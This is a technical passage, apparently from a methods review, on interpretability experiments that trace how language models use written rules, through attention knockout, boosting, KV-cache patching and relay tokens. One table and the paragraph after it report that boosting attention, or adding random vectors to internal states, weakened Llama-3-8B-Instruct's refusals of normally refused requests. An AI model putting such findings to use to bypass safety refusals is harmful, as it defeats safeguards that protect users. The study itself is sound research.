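Here $P$ is a randomly drawn prompt and $P_t$ is its token at position $t$. For instance, in "42 + 20 − 15", the state at "20" becomes the average over problems that have "20" in second place but other numbers around it. This average keeps what is typical of a second number in an arithmetic problem but loses the fact that the first number was 42.

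With this replacement in its first 15 layers, Llama-3-8B still solved nearly all the three-number additions it normally got right, even though no token in those layers received information about the particular numbers elsewhere in the prompt. It failed when the replacement covered 16 layers. Mamidanna and colleagues then repeated the test with harsher methods, including a mask that let each token attend only to itself and the first token. With each of these methods, the model got every addition wrong.

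The mask suggests that tokens have to attend to each other in the early layers, while the averages show that this attention doesn't have to carry the other tokens' specific content. These results can both be right, because the mask also removes general information, such as the fact that the prompt is an arithmetic problem. Blocking attention to an instruction is ambiguous in the same way, because it hides both the instruction's content and the fact that there is an instruction.

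For a written rule, the experimenter could leave attention intact but replace the key and value that the answer position receives from the field word with averages over many possible fields ("glyph", "fruit", "metal" and so on). A head could then still detect that the prompt requests a field, but not which one. If blocking attention lowers accuracy but this replacement doesn't, the model probably needed something other than the field's name. Averaging can cause problems too, because the mean of several words' keys may not resemble the key of any real word. Mamidanna and colleagues avoid part of this problem by keeping the token fixed, but an experimenter who wants to remove the token's identity can't do that.

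### Increasing attention instead

The converse test increases attention to the instruction. Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, add a positive constant $B$ to the scores of all instruction tokens, in every head and layer. This multiplies the exponentials of those scores by $e^B$, and a knockout is the limit as $B$ goes to minus infinity. In the three-token example, a factor of 2 raises the weight of "glyph" from 0.6 to 0.75. A factor of 19 raises it to 0.97 and lowers the weight of "sigma" from 0.3 to about 0.03. The model might then get strong input from the request and almost none from the record that contains the answer.

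Their theory, which the 2026 conference version, *Instruction Following by Principled Attention Boosting of Large Language Models*, also sets out, predicts this trade-off. It treats each layer as a set of if-then rules, some from the instruction and some from the rest of the prompt, which compete to determine the next state. If $m$ instruction rules and $k$ other rules apply at some step, then the influence that the other rules need to override the instruction grows by roughly

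$$\frac{m e^B + k}{m + k}.$$

With $B = 2.5$, $e^B$ is about 12. One instruction rule against four other rules gains a factor of 3.2, and four instruction rules against one other gain a factor of 9.9. Boosting should therefore help less when the instruction is a small part of the rules that apply, and too much boosting should suppress material that the task needs.

Guardieiro and colleagues first tested the theory on a small transformer trained to apply logical rules. As $B$ increased, it took more repetitions of a disruptive suffix to make the model drop a fact or skip a rule. Without such a suffix, accuracy fell only from 99.6% to 99.3% at $B = 2.5$. This model fits the theory's assumptions well, so the result is only weak evidence about whether rules compete in the same way in an ordinary language model.

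They then applied the method to Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 15 tasks, choosing the strength on separate validation items. These are the average success rates by type of task:

| Type of task | Instruction only | With boosting |
|---|---|---|
| Adopting a persona | 0.860 | 0.925 |
| Expressing an emotion | 0.693 | 0.880 |
| Answering normally refused requests | 0.000 | 0.594 |
| Question answering | 0.625 | 0.625 |
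| Avoiding toxic text | 0.640 | 0.620 |

The gain on refused requests is the largest but the least convincing as evidence about the instruction. Adding a random vector to the model's internal states raised success on those tasks to 0.825, so almost any disturbance may weaken refusals. On the emotion tasks, the score with random vectors was only 0.033, so disturbance is unlikely to explain the gain there.

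The predicted harm from boosting too much appears with another method, SpotLight, which raises attention to the instruction whenever its share falls below a target. With a target of 0.4, a model told to sound sad was asked how it defines art and described its sadness without answering. With the constant boost, even a multiplier of 19 produced a sad answer about art. Guardieiro and colleagues note that they tested only simple instructions and their theory covers only rules of a simple logical form.

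Boosting needs controls when used as a tracing experiment, as blocking does. None of their baselines applies an equal boost to tokens outside the instruction, and boosting every layer at once can't show which layers read the instruction. In the running example, one could boost the field line in a few layers at a time, using both prompts of the minimal pair. If the model reads the request in those layers, the boost should favour "sigma" when the line contains "glyph" and "orange" when it contains "fruit". A boost that favoured the same word in both prompts would have changed the output without making the model follow the rule more closely.

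## Checking whether blocked content travels through other tokens

Blocking the answer position's attention to the rule in every layer removes only the rule's direct effect. The full stop after the rule, a word of the query or a token of the chat template may already hold the rule's content, and the answer position can still attend to that token. The answer can therefore stay the same even though the model used the rule. Concluding from an unchanged answer that the model didn't use the rule is probably the most common false negative in knockout experiments.

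### A three-token example

Suppose a prompt has three tokens (a rule, a full stop and the answer position) and the model has two layers. Each token holds a single number instead of a vector. The rule token holds 1, and the other two start at 0. In each layer, the full stop adds 0.5 times the rule's number to its own. The answer position adds 0.2 times the rule's number and 0.8 times the full stop's number to its own.

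After layer 1, the full stop holds 0.5 and the answer position 0.2, because the full stop was still empty when the answer position read it. Layer 2 adds 0.2 from the rule and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 from the full stop, for a total of 0.8. Suppose that the model obeys the rule whenever this total is above 0.3, and that a block leaves the other weights unchanged:

| Blocked reads | Direct | Through the full stop | Total | Obeys the rule? |
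|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | Yes |
| Answer position from rule, both layers | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Yes |
| Full stop from rule, layer 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | Yes |
| All of these | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

Either block alone halves the signal without changing the answer. To remove the total effect, the experimenter has to cut three reads:

- the answer position's read of the rule in layer 1;
- the answer position's read of the rule in layer 2;
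- either the full stop's read of the rule in layer 1 or the answer position's read of the full stop in layer 2.

Cutting the full stop's read is cleaner, because the answer position can still read anything else the full stop holds. The two remaining reads don't matter. What the full stop reads in layer 2 comes too late to reach the answer position, and when the answer position reads the full stop in layer 1, the full stop doesn't yet hold any of the blocked content.

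A real prompt has an enormous number of possible chains, but each must start with a later token attending to a rule token. If the model moves information only by attention, blocking every later token from attending to the rule in every layer removes all of these chains. The experimenter's choice of where the rule ends matters, because a block that includes the closing full stop hides it along with the rule, while one that ends a token earlier lets later tokens attend to it.

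### A rule with almost no direct effect

A model stores the keys and values for a prompt's tokens in its *KV cache*. Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, used this cache to separate the routes through which a written rule affects the output. The prompt gave a customer-support agent the account's role and a rule to escalate the request, instead of carrying it out, if the role was a certain value. Changing the value named in the rule reversed the correct action without changing the account's role.

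Li copied keys and values from one prompt's cache into the other's and examined the decision at the final token. Later tokens kept their old states, so replacing only the changed rule token isolated its direct effect. In Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, this gave a restoration between −0.007 and 0.007, while replacing only the tokens after it gave 0.998 to 1.009. Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B showed the same pattern. In Pola and Balasubramanian's layer sweeps, however, patching the keyword in an early layer flipped the answer, because the later tokens recomputed their states from the new word.

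A few later tokens carried most of the effect in the first three models. The eight positions with the largest individual effects restored 0.74 to 0.79 of it, while eight random positions restored at most 0.035. In a related prompt where the account's role changed instead of the rule, the most influential positions included the punctuation at the end of the rule and the tokens specifying the answer format. In Gemma and Mistral, which Li tested on a different task, eight random positions restored about half of the effect. A short list of suspected relays can therefore miss much of the effect.

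Li argues that these tokens store the conclusion, such as "escalate". The role stayed constant, so the tokens were not merely copying it, but they might still have carried the changed word of the rule. Another test supports Li's view. When Li substituted the later tokens' states from a prompt with different inputs but the same correct action, the decision hardly changed. However, tokens that carried both the role and the rule's word could also produce this result.

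The direct share isn't always so small. When the answer nearly repeated a value given in the prompt, replacing that value's own keys and values restored 0.25 to 0.63. Xu and colleagues found a median direct share of 71% for application inputs in Qwen3-8B, one of the models in which Li found almost no direct share. Updating only the account's role in the cache also fully corrected Qwen3-8B's decision when the model reasoned first, since the reasoning tokens could attend to the role again, but had no effect when it answered directly.

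### What the image study's block left in place

Abhinandan and colleagues blocked the answer position from attending to the question in all 36 layers, which lowered the score by 5.6 points when the question came last. Every other token could still attend to the question, so the punctuation after it and the request to answer yes or no could copy its content and pass it on. They discuss this leakage and interpret the 5.6 points as what the direct read adds to whatever leaks through, not as the question's total effect.

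Blocking the direct read lowered accuracy from 0.588 to 0.532 over 250 yes/no items. If guessing scores about 0.5, the model lost 5.6 of the roughly 9 points it had scored above chance, so the direct read accounted for a large part of its success. Blocking a random stretch of text of the same size changed accuracy by at most 0.8 points.

The image results suggest the same kind of leak. With the question last, blocking the answer position's attention to the image didn't change accuracy. A question about an image normally can't be answered without it, so the image's content probably arrived through the question's tokens, which can attend to the image. With the question first, the same block lowered accuracy by 9.6 points. Abhinandan and colleagues conclude that the model computes its answer from the image when the question comes first. But the image tokens had also attended to the question,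 so the block may have removed some of the question's content too.

They also tried a wider block, applied to every token after the question. With the question first, blocking the image this way lowered accuracy by 20.4 points. They report this only as supporting evidence, because the wider block also cuts off the relay tokens and gives less clean results. Subtracting that drop leaves an accuracy of 0.372, well below guessing if yes and no are equally common. In this order, the tokens after the question include the image, so the block may have stopped parts of the image from attending to one another, which would do more damage than hiding the image from the answer.

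A changed state at a later token doesn't show that the token carries the blocked content. Abhinandan and colleagues placed two different questions before the same image and compared how each changed the image tokens. Only about 5% of the change depended on which question they asked, and the rest reflected the presence of a question. That 5% might still be enough for the model to use.

### Hiding a span after the model has processed it

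Whether relayed content survives a block depends on when the block is applied. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Positions Are Not Facts*, using facts that change. A history might state that Mike Mignola created the character Abe Sapien and works for Dark Horse Comics, and later name a different creator. Answering a question about the earlier records ("Who employs the creator of Abe Sapien?") still requires the old creator.

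Their mask hid the outdated records only after the model had processed the whole history. The question and the answer could no longer attend to them, but the tokens in between had already done so. A second operation rebuilt the states of those tokens with the records hidden and all positions unchanged, which amounts to blocking every later token. These are the accuracies on 600 questions about the earlier records:

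| Model | Full access | Records hidden afterwards | Later states rebuilt without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 88.2% | 74.0% | 32.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 85.8% | 80.2% | 60.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.0% | 82.3% | 44.8% |

In all three models, rebuilding reduced accuracy more than twice as much as hiding the records did. Using only the mask would have led an experimenter to badly underestimate how much the answers depended on the records.

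Several checks support this explanation. Moving the existing states to new positions without rebuilding them changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points. The gap between masking and full recomputation persisted on questions that the models got wrong without any history, so the models weren't simply answering from memory. Rebuilding also raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on questions about the current facts from 84.2% to 95.7%, an improvement that general damage is unlikely to produce.

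As a control, Zhou and colleagues hid the same number of tokens in a neutral note. In one task, a record read "Duration = 12 hours" and a later one changed the value to 18, with an instruction to use the earlier unit. Under the control, each of the eight models gave at least 59 complete answers out of 60. Hiding the first record increased every model's preference for the new value over the old one by 7 to 23 nats (units of log probability) more than the control did, but six models gave fewer complete answers. Some left out the unit, which the mask had hidden along with the number, while two Gemma models mostly failed to stop writing. Hiding only the number preserved all 60 answers in every model. A rule's span can likewise contain something that the answer needs for other reasons, and a neutral control of the same length won't reveal this.

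### Masking and editing the cache

An experimenter can overwrite a span's stored keys or values with zeros instead of masking the span. If this happens after the model has processed the prompt, later tokens keep what they have already copied, as with a late mask. The two methods differ in how they affect any remaining reads of the span.

A masked token receives no attention weight, but a token whose key is set to zero still receives some, possibly more than before. If its original score was −2, for instance, the new score of 0 is higher, so more of the content that the edit was meant to hide reaches the head's output. Setting the token's value vector to zero instead does remove that content.

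Zhou and colleagues compared these edits on 400 groups of histories. They measured how much more an edit favoured the right answer when a record was out of date than when it was still valid, after subtracting the effect of the same edit on an unrelated span of equal length. The results are in nats:

| Model | Mask | Zero keys | Zero values | Zero both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.29 | 2.60 | 1.79 | 2.25 |
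| Qwen3-8B | 1.98 | 1.89 | 2.86 | 1.88 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.40 | 0.91 | 2.74 | 2.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.47 | 1.34 | 2.69 | 3.18 |

In the two Llama models, zeroing the keys had a much weaker effect than masking. It also risked reducing those models' accuracy on questions about valid or unrelated facts, where the confidence intervals extended to losses of 37 to 60 points. Across nine models, none of the three zeroing edits reliably helped with outdated records while keeping other answers within 3 points of their original accuracy. Results from masks and from zeroed caches are therefore not interchangeable, even when both target the same tokens.

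Rebuilding the later states can also mislead. In another test, a prompt described two zones, gave one of them, and then updated it to the other. Rebuilding Gemma 4 31B's later states with the old zone hidden reduced its correct answers about that zone from 50 of 50 to 8, and the other 42 outputs were "UNKNOWN". But with only two zones, the model could still have worked out the old one from the update. The drop therefore reflects a change in how the model answers after rebuilding, and doesn't measure how much it had relied on the hidden record.

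### Which tokens tend to act as relays

The idea that some tokens collect information for others predates these studies. *Label Words are Anchors* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that, in prompts with solved examples, the examples' label words gather information in the shallow layers, and the deep layers extract it from them to make the prediction. Blocking the gathering step significantly hurt performance. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) found that punctuation and names summarise the sentiment of the text before them. Removing the direction that represents sentiment from the model's states reduced its above-chance accuracy at classifying film reviews by 76%. Removing the direction only at commas reduced that accuracy by 36%.

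Chat-template tokens may also carry the blocked content. Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, fine-tuned three models on 12 tasks, such as always answering in German. They then ran the original model on the cache that the fine-tuned model had produced for the same prompt. In Qwen2.5-7B, patching every prompt token except the last made the original model answer 78% to 97% of English prompts in German, depending on the fine-tuning learning rate. Skills such as extracting records in a fixed format generally didn't transfer.

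Loos and Eberle also extended the patched part of the cache one token at a time. For German and several other behaviours in Qwen2.5, the output distribution shifted sharply at some template tokens and at the model's own name in the system prompt. The user's message added little, but the template tokens after it shifted the distribution further, especially the last token of the prompt. In Qwen3.5-4B, which had no system prompt, almost the whole shift came at the nine template tokens before the answer. The template tokens and the model's name are the same in every training example, which may make it easy for fine-tuning to store a change there.

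This shows that template positions can hold information that governs a whole reply, so they are plausible relays. It doesn't test a written rule, because both models received the same prompt and the difference came from their weights. The model's name in the system prompt comes before the user's message and can't attend to it, so it can't relay a rule written there. Only the template tokens after the rule can copy it.

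### An order of blocks that separates the routes

Minimal pairs make leakage easy to measure. Run both prompts under the same block, and compute how much of the gap between their logit differences is left:

$$G = \frac{D'_{\text{source}} - D'_{\text{base}}}{D_{\text{source}} - D_{\text{base}}},$$

where the primes mark the blocked runs. If $G$ is 1, the block has removed none of the rule's content influence, and if it is 0, it has removed all of it. Suppose $D$ is −4 for "field: glyph" and +6 for "field: fruit" without a block, and −2 and +5 with one. Then $G$ is 0.7. A disturbance that shifts both runs equally cancels out, although one that shrinks all the logits doesn't.

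1. **Block the answer position only.** Stop it from attending to the field line in every layer. Any gap that remains must have travelled through other tokens.
2. **Block all later tokens.** $G$ now has to be 0, because every token after the field line has the same state in both runs. A remaining gap points to a faulty mask, another difference between the prompts, or layers that move information without attention. The answers themselves show how the model behaves without the request.
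3. **Block only the suspected relays.** Stop the closing punctuation, the query words or the template tokens from attending to the field line, but let the answer position attend to it. Blocking equally many random later tokens is a useful control here.

If the second step gives 0 as it should, the other two can be read together:

| $G$ with the answer position blocked | $G$ with the suspected relays blocked | Interpretation |
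|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | Near 1 | Direct reads carry the content |
| Near 1 | Near 0 | The suspected relays carry it |
| Near 1 | Near 1 | Either route is enough, or unlisted tokens carry the content |
| Near 0 | Near 0 | The model needs both routes together |
| In between | In between | Both routes probably contribute |

When both values are near 1, the experimenter should block the answer position and the suspected relays together. If $G$ falls to 0, either route alone was enough. If $G$ stays high, the content is travelling through other tokens, which may be passing it to the suspected relays, and the experimenter has to block more tokens until the gap disappears. For a model that reasons before it answers, the blocks also have to cover the reasoning tokens.

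## Separating a rule's meaning from its position

Patching and knockout both act on token positions, so an effect at the rule's position may come from the rule's meaning, its wording, its place in the prompt or its distance from the answer position.

A minimal pair isolates a rule's content at only one position in the prompt, and it doesn't show what information the patched state carries. If a prompt lists several rules and the second one applies, the state at the answer position might encode "return the fruit" or only "use the second rule", and either could lead the model to output "orange".

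### Changing one thing at a time

Further versions of the prompt can separate these possibilities:

| Change | In the running example | What stays the same | What a different result points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the rule, keep its place | "field: fruit" replaces "field: glyph" | Slot, format, distance | Content |
| Move the rule, keep its words | The field line goes before the record | Wording | Position |
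| Paraphrase the rule | "the entry that is not a fruit" | Meaning, slot | Wording |
| Insert matched irrelevant text | A neutral note after the field line | Wording, order | Distance, or the added text |
| Reverse two rules | The request for one word goes before the field line | Both rules, total length | Order |

Moving the field line ahead of the record changes its index, its distance from the answer and which tokens can attend to which. Neutral filler helps separate these effects. Filler at the start of the prompt shifts the rule's index without changing its distance from the answer, while filler after the rule increases that distance. However, filler after the rule can attend to it and might relay information about it to later tokens.

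Getting the same answer after paraphrasing a rule is good evidence that the model uses the rule's meaning only if a small edit that changes the meaning also changes the answer. "The entry that is not a fruit" and "the entry that is a fruit" share almost all their words but have different correct answers. A model that only matched the word "fruit" would answer "orange" to both.

Reversing two rules is a clean test of order because it keeps the prompt's content and length fixed. *Order Matters* (2025) studies position bias in instructions with several constraints. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), Mixtral-8x7B, Gemini and Claude models complied more often with constraints that came later in a list. Claude and Gemini complied especially often with the nineteenth constraint and much less often with the twentieth. This drop is hard to attribute to position alone, because only the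 longest prompts have a twentieth constraint, and nearly all the models complied less when a prompt had more than 15. To isolate the effect of position, an experimenter has to put the same constraints at each rank in lists of the same length.

### A two-by-two design

Crossing two rules with two places measures content influence and positional influence together. Suppose rule A is "field: glyph", rule B is "field: fruit", and each stands either before the record (early) or after it (late). The entries are invented values of $D$, the logit of "orange" minus the logit of "sigma":

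| | Rule A | Rule B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | −2 | +2 | 4 |
| Late | −4 | +6 | 10 |
| **Late minus early** | −2 | +4 | |

The *main effect* of each factor is its average effect over both levels of the other, and the *interaction* is the difference between the content effects at the two places:

$$\text{content} = \frac{4 + 10}{2} = 7, \qquad \text{position} = \frac{-2 + 4}{2} = 1, \qquad \text{interaction} = 10 - 4 = 6.$$

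Position matters more than the position effect of 1 suggests. That number measures only how much putting the rule late favours "orange" regardless of what the rule requests, perhaps because "orange" is on the last line of the record. In this example, the model also follows the rule more strongly when it comes late. That lowers $D$ for rule A and raises it for rule B, so it mostly cancels out of the position effect and appears in the interaction instead.

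The pattern is easier to see if we subtract the other answer's logit from the requested answer's logit. The scores are then 2 and 2 for the early rules and 4 and 6 for the late ones, which gives a position effect of 3. Accuracy would not show this effect, because the model gives the requested answer in all four cells.

To combine this design with patching, the experimenter patches rule B's state into rule A's prompt, once with the rule early and once with it late. If the patch raises $D$ by 3 in both positions, restoration is 3/4 = 0.75 early and 3/10 = 0.3 late, so it is best to report the raw changes as well. Detecting a U-shaped effect also requires a third position in the middle of the prompt.

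### Which part of an instruction gathers the evidence

*Instruction Anchor* uses attention knockout to separate the effect of an instruction's content from that of its position. Each of its 2,000 items pairs an image with a text that supports a different answer, and an instruction specifies which one to follow. The main analysis covers items on which Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B followed the instruction.

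To measure a block's effect, the researchers compare two sets of words, up to ten that express the answer from the named source and up to ten that express the competing answer. They rescale the model's probabilities so that these words sum to one, then compute

$$I = \operatorname{sign}\!\left[\tilde{P}(Y_{\text{named}}) - P(Y_{\text{named}})\right] \sum_{y} P(y)\,\ln\frac{P(y)}{\tilde{P}(y)},$$

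where $P$ and $\tilde{P}$ are the rescaled probabilities before and after the block, and $Y_{\text{named}}$ is the set of words for the answer from the named source. A negative score means that the blocked route had helped the model follow the instruction. With one word on each side, a shift from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4 gives −0.23. Because it compares only the two sets of words, the score can miss general damage, as the logit difference can.

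The instruction came after the image and the text, so its tokens could attend to both. Blocking the instruction tokens' attention to the named source made the score much more negative, while blocking the generated tokens' direct attention to that source barely changed the score. In the deep layers, blocking the generated tokens' attention to the instruction made the model follow the instruction much less often. Information from the source therefore seems to reach the answer mainly through the instruction's tokens.

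The instruction tokens might relay evidence to the answer simply because they are close to it. To test this, the researchers compared the tokens that name the source with a nearby request to answer in a single word. Cutting the evidence off from the source-naming tokens had a large effect, while cutting it off from the format request had almost none. The pattern held when the two instructions swapped places, and also under two other wordings of the source instruction, one asking the model to prioritise the text and the other asking it to ignore visual content.

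The swap is good evidence that nearness to the answer doesn't explain the difference. But both instructions stayed after the image and the text, so the experiment tests only a small range of positions. If an instruction came before the image and the text, its tokens couldn't receive information from either, whatever the instruction's content.

The comparison also doesn't isolate meaning, because the source-naming sentence both mentions text and visual content and helps decide between the two answers, while the format request does neither. A sentence such as "the text and the image may disagree" would be a better control because it mentions both sources without choosing one. If its tokens gathered as much evidence as the source-naming sentence's tokens, the words "text" and "image" might be enough to explain the effect.

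Another test inserted a general system prompt, telling the model to be helpful and follow all instructions, either before both instructions or between them. The result was the same, but the paper is inconsistent about how it grouped the new tokens. The text and the figure's main caption group them with the format request, while the captions of the two relevant panels group them with the source-naming tokens. If they were grouped with the format request, the test would be a useful control, because it would show that a longer stretch of unrelated instruction gathers little evidence. If they were grouped with the source-naming tokens, the block that had the large effect also covered the general prompt, so the test couldn't show that the prompt was unimportant.

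Most of these blocks test what the instruction's tokens collect from the image and the text, not how the model processes the rule itself, because every later token can still attend to the instruction's words. Blocking the generated tokens' attention to the instruction cuts them off from the rule, but also from the evidence collected there. Patching "text" into the position of "image" in the same sentence would test the rule's content more directly.

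The researchers also tried a task with longer answers, in which Qwen2.5-VL-7B described an image despite a misleading text. They blocked attention to the image in layers 14 to 16 only and scored the descriptions with METEOR, which measures agreement with reference captions:

| Tokens that could not attend to the image | METEOR |
|---|---|
| None | 20.0 |
| Misleading text | 19.6 |
| Generated tokens | 20.0 |
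| Instruction | 2.3 |

The instruction's tokens are clearly an important route to the output here too. But a score of 2.3 doesn't show whether the model described the misleading text or stopped producing usable descriptions.

### Heads that follow the instruction, or heads that favour a source

In the same study, the researchers looked for the attention heads responsible. They converted the states at the instruction's tokens into scores for answer words. These scores favoured the answer from the named source about half the time in shallow layers, which is chance level, and more than 95% of the time in deep layers. The researchers then ranked the heads by how much each one's output at these tokens shifted the scores towards that answer.

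Blocking the top 40 heads (about 5% of all heads) by setting their output to zero reduced text-following from 100% to about 40% on items the model had answered correctly. Blocking 40 random heads had little effect. On items where the model had used the wrong source, amplifying the top 30 heads raised the share that followed the instruction from 0 to about 60%. Very strong amplification, by a factor of 18, brought that share back to nearly zero.

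The effect of blocking is unlikely to come from general damage to the model. With 30 heads blocked, accuracy went from 63.1% to 63.3% on questions about text in images, from 68.3% to 66.9% on a knowledge test, and from 66.4% to 65.3% on a test of following other instructions.

The heads may still play no part in reading the rule. A head that favours the text's answer under every instruction would rank highly when the instruction names the text and poorly when it names the image. Blocking it would reduce text-following, and amplifying it would increase text-following. Many of the heads could be of this kind, since only five of the top 40 for text-following were also in the top 40 for image-following. Those five favour whichever source the instruction names, as a head that responds to the rule should, but blocking only these shared heads hardly changed the model's behaviour.

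A two-by-two design that blocks each set of heads under each instruction could separate the explanations. If the text-following heads favour the text regardless of the instruction, blocking them should help the model when the instruction names the image. If they act only when the instruction names the text, blocking them should make no difference when it names the image.

### Task words and template tokens in robot models

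The format request in *Instruction Anchor* is still an instruction, but some tokens in a prompt belong only to the template, and a model might need them for reasons unrelated to the task. *VLA-Trace* separates template tokens from task words in the robot-control model π0.5, whose prompt consists of images, a start marker, the task's words and a newline. In every layer, the researchers prevented the tokens that produce the robot's movements from attending to chosen parts of this prompt.

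Blocking the task's words cost only 1.3 points of success on average over four suites of simulated tasks. Blocking the start marker and the newline cost 8.5 points. The averages hide large differences between the suites, and another intervention explains part of them. In π0.5, the images and the text can attend to each other in both directions while the model processes the prompt, and the researchers also blocked this exchange. These are the success rates in percent, from 200 attempts in each cell:

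| Blocked | LIBERO-10 | Goal | Spatial | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.5 | 96.0 | 98.5 | 99.5 |
| Movement tokens from task words | 86.0 | 97.0 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Movement tokens from start marker and newline | 57.5 | 97.5 | 99.0 | 99.5 |
| Movement tokens from all text | 39.0 | 96.5 | 99.0 | 98.0 |
| Images and text from each other | 0.0 | 11.5 | 77.0 | 71.5 |
| Images and text from each other, and movement tokens from all text | 71.5 | 10.5 | 70.5 | 46.0 |

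Only LIBERO-10, a suite of long, multi-step tasks, depended much on direct reads of the text. The template tokens mattered more than the task's words on this suite. They may have relayed the instruction, because even the start marker can attend to it in this model. They may also have absorbed unused attention, as a prompt's first token often does. Blocking all the text lowered performance by 54.5 points, 11 more than the combined drop from the two partial blocks. With 200 attempts in each condition, that excess could still be due to chance.

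*VLA-Trace* concludes that the dominant route from the images to the movements limits the role of language in π0.5. This fits the results for the direct reads, but the last row suggests a different conclusion for the Goal suite. The blocks in that row leave the instruction no route to the movements, and success on Goal fell to 10.5%, about the rate expected from picking one of its ten tasks at random. General damage can't fully explain this drop, because the same blocks left success at about 70% on two other suites. The model therefore does need the instruction on Goal. Since blocking the direct reads alone did no harm, the instruction's content must normally be able to travel through the image tokens.

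LIBERO-10 shows the opposite problem. The model completed 71.5% of its attempts without any access to the instruction, so the images alone must often identify the task. But success fell to 0% when the movement tokens could attend to text tokens that had never attended to the images. The text was correct, so the unfamiliar internal states of its tokens probably disrupted the movements. The 0% score is therefore weak evidence of how much the model normally relies on the rule.

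The results for OpenVLA, a second robot model, are less specific. Its template puts the task inside a question about what action the robot should take. Blocking the newline lowered success by 0.4 points on average, while blocking the rest of the prompt lowered it to zero on every suite. The second block covered both the task's words and the surrounding question, so we can't tell which of them mattered.

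The researchers also changed the instruction's wording while keeping its position and template. Replacing "moka pot" with "frypan" reduced the robot's success rate from 75% to 30%, but replacing "tomato sauce" with "ketchup" changed it only from 55% to 60%. Of the seven edits, three reduced success by 45 to 60 percentage points, and the others ranged from a loss of 10 to a gain of 25. The words therefore have some influence, but a fall in success doesn't show whether the robot tried to follow the new instruction or was confused by it. Recording which object it moved towards would help distinguish the two.

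### Does the model retrieve a slot or its content?

When a prompt contains several items and asks about one, the model might find that item by its position in the list or by its content. Reversing the order of the items in the source prompt helps distinguish these two methods, because they would then lead to different answers.

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) used short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. In one base story, the drinks are beer and then coffee, and the right answer is "coffee". The source story reverses the order of the characters and containers and introduces new drinks, so its answer, "tea", comes first. The researchers copied the state at the last token from the source run into the base run, one layer at a time.

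In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, patching between layers 34 and 52 made the model answer "beer", which is wrong for both prompts. The state must have carried something like "the first drink", which the model then looked up in the base story. A state that identified the character by name would have left the answer at "coffee". From about layer 56 on, the patch produced "tea" in all 80 cases, so by then the state held the final answer.

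With only two items, a slot is easy to keep track of. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used up to 20 and designed their prompts so that three kinds of retrieval each give a different answer. This is a version with four:

| Place | Base prompt | Source prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
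| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

The patch replaces the last token's state just before the layer where the model retrieves the answer. The source question is about the second pair, so the model answers "jam" if the patched state carries the slot. It answers "ale" if the state carries the name "Ann", and "pie" if the state points directly to the word "pie". If the patch has no effect, the answer stays "tea".

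"Pie" is also the source prompt's own answer, so the state might already have contained that word. To test this, the researchers replaced "pie" in the source prompt with "cod", which doesn't occur in the base prompt. The patched model didn't output "cod". The same patch one layer later did produce "cod", so the model could output a word missing from its prompt. The earlier state therefore contained a pointer to the answer rather than the answer itself.

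The slot almost entirely determined the answer when it was first or last in a list of 20, but it accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the remaining errors fell on neighbouring slots, as if the model encoded the position only roughly, and the names and direct pointers helped identify the exact slot. The pattern appeared in all nine models tested, from 2 to 72 billion parameters.

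Gur-Arieh and colleagues also built a formula that sums the three kinds of evidence, with a broad peak around the slot and sharp peaks for the other two. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, its predictions for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 0.95. Predictions from the exact slot alone scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for treating all items as equally likely.

Longer lists also have more tokens, so the researchers padded shorter lists with neutral sentences to match the length of the 20-item lists. The results changed little, which means the number of items mattered more than the length of the prompt. But with 10,000 tokens of filler between the items, information about the slot almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first item, and retrieval by name also weakened. The overall pattern stayed the same when the researchers mixed 12 phrasings of each statement,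 so it doesn't depend on one repeated sentence form.

### An order label is different from a token's position

In apparent contrast, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) found in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* that position hardly matters for such retrieval. They told LLaMA-30B that one person lives in the capital of France and another in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city one of them lives in. This model adds position information when an attention head compares queries with keys, so an experimenter can change a state's apparent position without changing the state itself.

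Gradually exchanging the apparent positions of the two people had almost no effect on the answers. Exchanging the countries' positions had a small effect, but this was a bias towards recent tokens that made the later country more likely for both people, so it didn't change which person went with which country.

The researchers then averaged the difference between the states of first-mentioned and second-mentioned items, and used this vector to edit the states, swapping whatever marks an item as first or second. Doing this to only the people or only the countries reduced accuracy from at least 99% to at most 3%, because the model matched each person with the wrong country. Doing it to both restored accuracy to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same size had no such effect.

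These results fit together if the model labels each item by its order and stores that label in the item's state. Changing a state's apparent position leaves its label intact, so the pairings survive. Patching in a state with a different label changes which item the model selects. The "positional" retrieval that Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe would then depend on an item's order in the list, not its token index. Under this explanation, moving a rule past another rule changes its order label, but moving it by adding filler does not, so experiments should treat the two separately.

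### From entities to rules

None of these experiments tested how a model retrieves a written rule, so applying their results to instructions is an inference. The word for a person or a drink is usually one token, while a rule extends over many, and its meaning may depend on all of them. Several rules can also apply at once. A model told to write politely, in French and in under 50 words has to follow all three rules rather than select one from a list, so there may be no slot to retrieve.

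The inference is more plausible when the prompt makes one rule apply and excludes the others. A test could list four rules that each link a tag to a field, followed by a record and a tag:

| Place | Base prompt | Source prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | red: return the glyph | blue: return the glyph |
| 2 | blue: return the fruit | red: return the metal |
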